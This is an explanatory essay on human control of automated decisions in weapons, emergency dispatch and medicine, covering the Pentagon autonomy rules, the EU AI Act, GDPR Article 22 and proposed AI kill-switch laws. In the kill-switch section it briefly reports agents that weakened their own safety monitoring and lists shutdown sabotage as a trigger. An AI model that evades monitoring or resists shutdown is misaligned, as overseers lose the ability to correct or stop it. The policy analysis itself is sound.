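The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and called in 2005 for more operator involvement and control. It pointed out that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights during the main month of the war, so even very rare failures could cause friendly-fire deaths. If Patriot mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a threat, it would make about four such mistakes in 41,000 flights. The batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so nearly a third of the system's alarms would be false.

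In a mass missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, the same error rate would matter much less, and waiting for consent could be disastrous. Automatic mode is therefore easiest to justify during such an attack. Like the grid company's storm powers, it should end when conditions change.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No revised text appears to have become public by early December.

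The Pentagon may have written a new version, since it does not publish all its rules. By law, however, it must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best public guide to the rules.

NSPM-11 gives few clues about what the new directive will require. It orders the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command and holds commanders responsible for using AI lawfully. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines to mean that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A weapon could meet that definition even if no one approves its attacks beforehand.

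NSPM-11 is clearer about who may switch a system off. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. The government reserves for itself the power to override a system. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Liang describes the Pentagon's response as coercive.

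The Pentagon had already begun to plan for greater autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes revised doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure by which US forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved the doctrine in April 2026 without public disclosure. The doctrine anticipates a move from the current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them.

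When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both accounts can be true, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine is about the future. But the official's statement leaves the Pentagon to decide which decisions are critical. The doctrine's phrase "human monitoring" is just as vague, and could describe an officer who has a minute to stop each attack or one who reads about it afterwards.

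### The Senate's draft and the five-second proposal

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the rules more specific in its draft of the defence act for 2027, which it finished on 10 June. Liang reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would require that people be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control if it fails. The system would have to give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and record which targets it selected and why. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

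These requirements would improve operators' chances of stopping an attack and let investigators find out why the system made it, but they would not require human consent to each attack. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. It also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that systems work, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

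The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues. The House passed its bill on 22 July, but the Senate had not taken up the committee's version by mid-November, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Both bills expire if Congress does not pass a compromise by 3 January 2027. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate's autonomy rules are based, is in line to chair the committee after that.

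ARI also wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

ARI bases the figure partly on a laboratory study of how long drivers need to understand a traffic scene. It interprets the research as showing that people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding, and that extra time helps little after about seven. ARI presents five seconds as the lowest defensible limit and agrees that operators also need training, a clear display and commanders who expect them to question the system.

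Engineers can build a fixed minimum into a weapon, and inspectors can test it. But a driver looking for a gap in traffic has an easier job than an officer deciding whether a distant vehicle is military. ARI itself argues that operators cannot process and override a recommendation in an engagement that lasts ten seconds or less. By that reasoning, five seconds is too short for a real check.

The exemption for defensive systems also greatly weakens the proposal. It would probably cover Patriot, so the rule would not have applied to the shootdowns that ARI uses as evidence. The rule would matter more for weapons such as a drone searching for tanks. A drone that has circled for an hour can often wait a minute for an answer, so a five-second minimum is too short.

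ARI also does not make clear whether an attack goes ahead if the operator does not respond. It says the delay preserves some possibility of intervention, which suggests that the attack proceeds unless the operator vetoes it. But it also says the delay keeps a human in the loop, which suggests that the operator must consent. Many operators will not answer within five seconds, so the rule chosen would decide whether most attacks went ahead.

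### The counter-drone memo

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has tried to speed up an earlier stage, the approval of equipment before use. Unauthorised drones had been flying over US bases. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 requires officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone systems as an operational risk.

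Under the memo described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Any refusal needs a signed explanation, which goes to the task force leading the counter-drone effort. If an official has not answered a request after 30 days, the request is not automatically approved, but the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

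In a corrected copy of counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

The memo makes officials consider the harm from doing nothing, but it does not change the rules on when troops may fire at a drone. Refusals require extra paperwork, which makes approval easier. Favouring approval is sensible for a passive sensor, which cannot hurt anyone if it fails. But officials should have to explain approvals as carefully as refusals when a weapon could bring a drone down on a neighbouring town.

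### Nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to a fixed rule requiring human decisions in the case of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In 2024, it barred national security agencies from using AI to remove that human from the loop, in guidance issued with National Security Memorandum 25, its policy on AI in national security.

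NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons. The ban in the 2024 guidance has therefore lapsed, unless the administration has restored it in the classified annex or the new AI policy that NSPM-11 ordered.

In the defence act for 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons, but it has not explicitly banned the use of AI in decisions to use them. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

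At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment with no means of verification. Biden left office two months later, so the commitment now depends on whether Xi and Biden's successors honour it.

A ban on automated launch decisions is easier to justify than a consent rule for a ship's gun. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people and start a war that kills many more, and no later order could undo it. A launch decision therefore needs several independent checks, not just one person's approval.

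A president also needs reliable information to fully control the launch decision. If AI has selected everything on the screen and the president has only a few minutes to respond to a warning, the president's approval may add little human control. The 2022 commitment covered this problem because it applied to informing the decision as well as carrying it out. The Senate's draft is narrower and leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made in a separate bill, to ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons.

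### When review is slower than the action

Commanders are accountable for every class of weapon they use. Critics object that if an attack is over before anyone can review it, the commander is accountable for a decision that nobody made. In ARI's view, an operator who cannot understand and stop the attack in time is only witnessing an automated decision, even if the commander is named in the record afterwards.

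The objection also applies to slower attacks if there are too many to check. If targeting software proposes a target every twenty seconds and a careful check takes an officer five minutes, a commander needs fifteen officers to keep up. With only three, the team can check one target in five and must either drop the rest or approve them unchecked. If it approves them, the software in effect chooses four out of five targets, even though a human has signed off on every strike.

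Supporters of the current rules reply that the commander made the decision earlier. A commander who orders a weapon into automatic mode chooses where it may operate, for how long and against what. The directive takes this approach by requiring care from the people who authorise a weapon's use as well as those who operate it. A ship's captain who switches on a gun during a missile attack knows roughly what it will fire at and why, and can fairly be held responsible for the result.

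This reply is convincing only if the commander could foresee what the weapon would do. Older systems such as Patriot follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace how inputs lead to outputs. Systems that learn from data are harder to predict in new surroundings. ARI cites Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis software, whose training data came from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the military tried to use it to follow refugees in Ukraine, it was of little use until developers added images from there. A commander who authorised a weapon based on tests in one country might know little about how it would behave in another.

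The directive therefore requires that a way to monitor changes in a weapon's surroundings, data and use be in place before the weapon goes into service. Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon does not plan for this consistently. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office asked ten officials about ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey cannot show how many weapons lack monitoring.

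A commander's authorisation should state the area, the period, the types of target, the maximum number of attacks and the conditions that end it. For a Patriot battery, automatic mode might last thirty minutes after a warning of a mass missile attack. It would end sooner if friendly aircraft entered the area, and each launch would then require consent again. If a commander can't set such limits because nobody knows how the weapon will behave, each target should require consent.

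## Civil law and responsibility for the outcome

Hospitals, grid companies and emergency services answer to regulators and courts for how they divide decisions between people and machines. In the European Union, the AI Act sets rules on human oversight for *high-risk* systems. These include AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and ambulance dispatch, and AI used as a safety component in certain products. The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer, which uses it, must choose those people.

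### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online copy of the rule on oversight, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on its output
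- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state

Giving overseers these abilities does not require the system to wait for their consent before it acts. A dispatch system could comply by waiting for approval, or by sending an ambulance immediately and letting a person recall it. Hard protection, which blocks a person's instruction for a time, is harder to reconcile with the Act, because the overseer must be able to override the system "in any particular situation". The words "appropriate and proportionate" leave some room for it, and courts will have to decide how much.

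Article 14 does require consent for remote biometric identification, that is, recognising people from a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator.

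Suppose a railway lawfully uses face recognition to look for a confused patient who has wandered out of a hospital on a freezing night. If a camera finds a match on a platform, two trained people must confirm it before staff act on it. The rule has no exception for urgency. EU or national law can waive it where it is considered disproportionate, but only for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The railway therefore needs two trained people on duty all night, or staff may be unable to act on a match in time.

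The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the right competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If the deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. A dispatch centre might have to do this at the height of a storm, so its staff need a manual procedure they have practised.

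### Which emergency systems are high-risk

The Act's list covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances, sets the priority for dispatching them, or triages emergency patients. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European association for emergency numbers, points out that the Act does not ban these systems. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of where the boundary lies:

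| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls by urgency and routes responders | Yes | It sets priorities and dispatches |
| Flags waiting calls as life-threatening, while a person decides which to answer first | Yes | It still classifies the calls |
| Orders patients in an emergency department by priority | Yes | It performs triage |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and clearly recommends where to send crews | Yes | It has a decisive role in dispatch |
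| Interprets weather data before a likely fire, for analysts and a commander to evaluate | No | It only prepares a human assessment |
| Transcribes calls and picks out keywords | No | It does not evaluate or classify the call |

A system can therefore be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. This makes sense because a call-taker who sees the label "not urgent" may leave the caller waiting. The grid company's switching system would probably be high-risk too, since the Act also lists safety components in the supply of electricity.

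The rules for all these uses will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The EU postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027 in an amendment known as the AI Omnibus. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the postponement partly to delays in technical standards and official guidance. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to issue final ones, so some of the draft's examples could change.

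The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. A hospital that did only this would have little reason to expect its overseers to catch mistakes.

### Automated decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

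Article 22 applies to an emergency decision only if a system uses personal data to decide something important about an individual and no person takes a real part in the decision. If the grid company's system cuts off a district because a line is overloaded, it is not deciding about any individual, so Article 22 does not apply. If an ambulance service's system puts a caller at the bottom of the queue and nobody reviews that, Article 22 probably applies.

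Article 22 of the GDPR allows a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. It has no exception for emergencies. Other parts of the GDPR let an organisation use health data to protect the life of somebody who cannot consent, but Article 22 does not extend that permission to fully automated decisions. Such a decision needs either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest if it relies on health data. An unconscious patient cannot give explicit consent, so a service would need such a law to automate triage completely.

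Adding a person who clicks "approve" may not be enough to avoid Article 22. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *SCHUFA* case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A dispatcher who nearly always follows a machine's ranking could be in a similar position to the lender, although the case did not involve an emergency.

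The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. These were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Treating a patient who cannot consent

Doctors normally need a patient's consent, but the law makes an exception in an emergency. Article 8 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights, allows doctors to immediately give any medically necessary treatment that benefits the patient's health when an emergency prevents them from obtaining consent. An American appeals court set out a similar exception in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) for patients who cannot consent, if the harm from not treating them is imminent and greater than the harm the treatment threatens.

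The exception has limits. A patient who is awake and able to decide may still refuse treatment, even if refusing will be fatal. The Oviedo Convention also requires doctors to take account of wishes that an unconscious patient expressed earlier.

The exception concerns the consent of the affected person and leaves operator consent open. Defibrillators, which restore a normal heartbeat with an electric shock, come in versions that show the difference:

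| | A person triggers the shock | The machine gives the shock by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **The patient agreed beforehand** | A doctor's planned treatment of an irregular heartbeat | An implanted defibrillator |
| **The patient cannot agree** | A public defibrillator with a shock button | A fully automatic public defibrillator |

The emergency exception covers both semi-automatic and fully automatic public defibrillators, so it is not a reason to choose one over the other. The choice depends on how reliably the machine recognises a dangerous heart rhythm and on what the rescuer can add. A rescuer who knows nothing about heart rhythms can still see whether someone is touching the patient and could be shocked too. A fully automatic device relies on a spoken warning to prevent this.

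To justify letting an AI system give emergency drugs without a clinician's approval, a hospital would need evidence that the system chooses drugs and doses safely, and that waiting for a clinician would do more harm than the clinician would prevent. The fact that the patient was unconscious would not be enough.

### What Europe's scientific advisers recommend

Eight experts wrote SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) in under six months, at the request of the European Commission's emergency coordination centre. They found that AI performs best on well-defined tasks with a lot of data, such as early warning and assessing damage from satellite images. They considered it less suitable for new situations, highly varied contexts, and decisions that involve moral choices or trade-offs.

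SAPEA holds that AI should strengthen human judgment instead of replacing it, and recommends "appropriate human control". A dispatcher could not tell from this phrase, or from the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", whether an ambulance may leave without approval. The review is more useful for separating tasks AI can do alone from those that need a human decision. A centre could let AI map flooded streets by itself, but have people decide which of two villages to evacuate first.

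AI has improved considerably since December 2025, so the group's view of how well it handles new situations may already be out of date. The group's caution about moral choices is likely to remain relevant for longer. Even perfect predictions of deaths would not settle whether to save more people or give priority to people earlier rescues had missed. Someone with public authority has to make that choice, though they can make it before the flood.

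### Proposals for emergency shutdown

In 2026 several politicians proposed laws that would let somebody stop an entire AI model. On 18 November the Governor of California announced recommendations that include a state power to order an immediate shutdown (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could use this power when a company refuses to contain its own system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

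Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that people will lose control, before ordering a shutdown. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order. The proposal needs legislation, and California's lawmakers do not return until 7 December.

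U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to slow down or shut down a dangerous system, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year. The secretary could act if, for example, a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction or subverted its monitoring, or if its unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The developer would carry out the order, which might require disabling only one capability.

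OpenAI's agents that weakened their own safety monitoring in 2026 might have met this test. A trigger this broad is easier to defend when the mildest available order is minor.

The Frontier Act, another House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but leave its use to the developer. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track it, News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three shutdown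 proposals on 23 November, none of which had become law.

These powers would also affect organisations that had done nothing wrong. If the government shut down the model behind the hospital's security software, the hospital could lose that software during an attack. To address this, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government require developers to move such services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Developers would have to warn users only where possible, so the hospital should practise working without the software.

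Britain wants an international agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which the G20 group of large economies would sign at a summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
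- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands.

Even this plan would not require consent to each action, because stepping in when something goes wrong is a human override. The plan also faces opposition from President Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

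### Blame without control

Even when a law requires a human overseer, it may not be fair to blame that person for a failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame human operators for failures they had little control over. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

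One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a control panel light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators then mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling, but the panel's designers had made that mistake much more likely.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) raised the opposite worry in *The Responsibility Gap*. If a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may be unable to predict what it will do, so it may be unfair to blame any of them, which would leave nobody responsible for the harm. The two problems can occur together, since people who want somebody to blame may blame whoever was nearest.

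One objection to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the machine. A manager who deploys a system knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour is responsible for taking that risk, even if the particular accident is unexpected. Compensation also does not always depend on finding someone at fault. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim against the maker of a defective AI system without proving negligence. But a family can receive compensation without learning who made the decision, and without the organisation learning what to change.

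Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for keeping people responsible in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. *Tracing* requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person who understood both what the system could do and their own moral responsibility for it.

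Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An implanted defibrillator can meet both if it reliably detects the rhythms that its designers and the patient's doctor meant it to treat, and if those people understand its limits. Somebody who approves every action may still understand too little for the outcome to be fairly traced to them. The theory does not specify how much understanding is enough, and people may disagree about whose reasons the system should follow, so it works better as a set of questions for designers than as a legal test.

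### Whether oversight rules can do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) compares what 41 policies expect of overseers with research on how people use algorithms. Green's harsher conclusion is that people often cannot do what the policies ask. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and may add errors of their own.

Green argues that such rules can do harm. An agency may adopt a flawed system because it expects a person to catch the mistakes, so the rule makes the system look legitimate without making it safe. When the system does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who signed off. Green would shift the burden to institutions by requiring an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to show that the use is appropriate and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the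 plan and reject it.

One could reply that these failures come from poor working conditions, which organisations can improve. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. An organisation can provide much of this by giving overseers separate evidence, enough time, and managers who do not punish refusals.

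The reply is right about many slow decisions, but it does not justify a rule that leaves people too little time to check. It also needs evidence, and Green and the defenders of oversight should agree on that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests that range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether overseers prevent harm. A checklist could confirm that a hospital has a trained overseer and a stop button, but only an experiment, such as planting wrong proposals, would show if the overseer misses most mistakes.

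### Ten seconds in a dispatch centre

Suppose an ambulance dispatcher has one free ambulance and two callers. An AI system has listened to both calls and proposes sending the ambulance to a man with a broken leg. The dispatcher knows about the other caller only from the system's summary, "anxiety, fast breathing, low urgency". The dispatcher has ten seconds to answer and approves. The other caller dies of a heart attack. She had mentioned pain in her arm, but the system left it out of the summary.

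This centre might formally satisfy much of the AI Act, because the dispatcher had training and could have refused. But nobody can tell from a summary alone that it omits a symptom, so the oversight was probably not effective. The approval also may not count as meaningful human involvement under the GDPR.

If an inquiry blamed the dispatcher alone, it would make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Most of the responsibility belongs to the manager who set the ten-second limit and to whoever decided that dispatchers would see only a summary. The vendor is also responsible if it did not test what its summaries leave out. This case has no responsibility gap, because anyone could have foreseen that a summary might omit something important. The dispatcher's share would grow if she had ignored a warning on the screen or had seen the same fault before and not reported it.

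The centre could give dispatchers more time to check each proposal. If it receives 40 proposals an hour, spending ten seconds on each takes a dispatcher less than seven minutes. Spending ninety seconds on each, enough to replay the important part of a call, would take the whole hour. If the centre asked for the ninety-second check only when two callers competed for the same ambulance, and this happened ten times an hour, those checks would take fifteen minutes.

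But those ninety seconds could also kill somebody. It would be better to let the system send the ambulance immediately, while a dispatcher listens to the other call and can redirect the crew on the way. This replaces the consent rule with autonomous action and a human override. It would save time, give the dispatcher a real chance to find the mistake, and make clear that the system made the first decision.

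### Making responsibility traceable

To find out who was responsible, an investigator needs to know who made each decision that shaped the outcome, including those from months earlier. The centre should name an owner for each one in advance:

| Decision | Owner | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Let the system rank calls | The centre's director | The signed delegation, its limits and the test results |
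| Give dispatchers ten seconds | The operations manager | The reasons for the figure and the expected workload |
| Show a summary instead of the call | The head of IT, with the vendor | What summaries leave out, and how often |
| Send this ambulance | The dispatcher on duty | The screen as it appeared, the answer and the time |

An owner must have the power to change the decision. If the operations manager cannot hire more dispatchers, whoever controls the budget should share ownership of the time limit. Owners also change jobs, so the centre should suspend any delegation without a current owner until somebody takes ownership of it.

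*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not proof of oversight. Organisations need to document the named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The log of requests and answers should therefore also include every override. Otherwise an investigator could not tell whether dispatchers had been correcting the same fault for weeks.

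Under the AI Act, deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for an inquiry or a lawsuit. The German investigators published their report on the collision over Überlingen almost two years after it happened. An organisation should therefore preserve all records of a serious incident, including the version of the software, as soon as it occurs. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer to preserve the model and its operating records once the developer receives an order.

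The organisation should then review the event, ideally within days, while people still remember what they saw and why they acted. In aviation, international rules separate accident investigation from punishment. The sole aim of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, which makes people more willing to admit mistakes, and courts can judge guilt separately. The review should also cover near misses and correct refusals, because a centre that studies only deaths will learn slowly. If it finds that dispatchers could not have caught the error, the owner of the time limit has to change it or withdraw the delegation.

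In February 2004, a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision over Überlingen killed the controller. About three months later, the investigators published their findings, including that management had tolerated a single controller working at night. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic company of negligent homicide.
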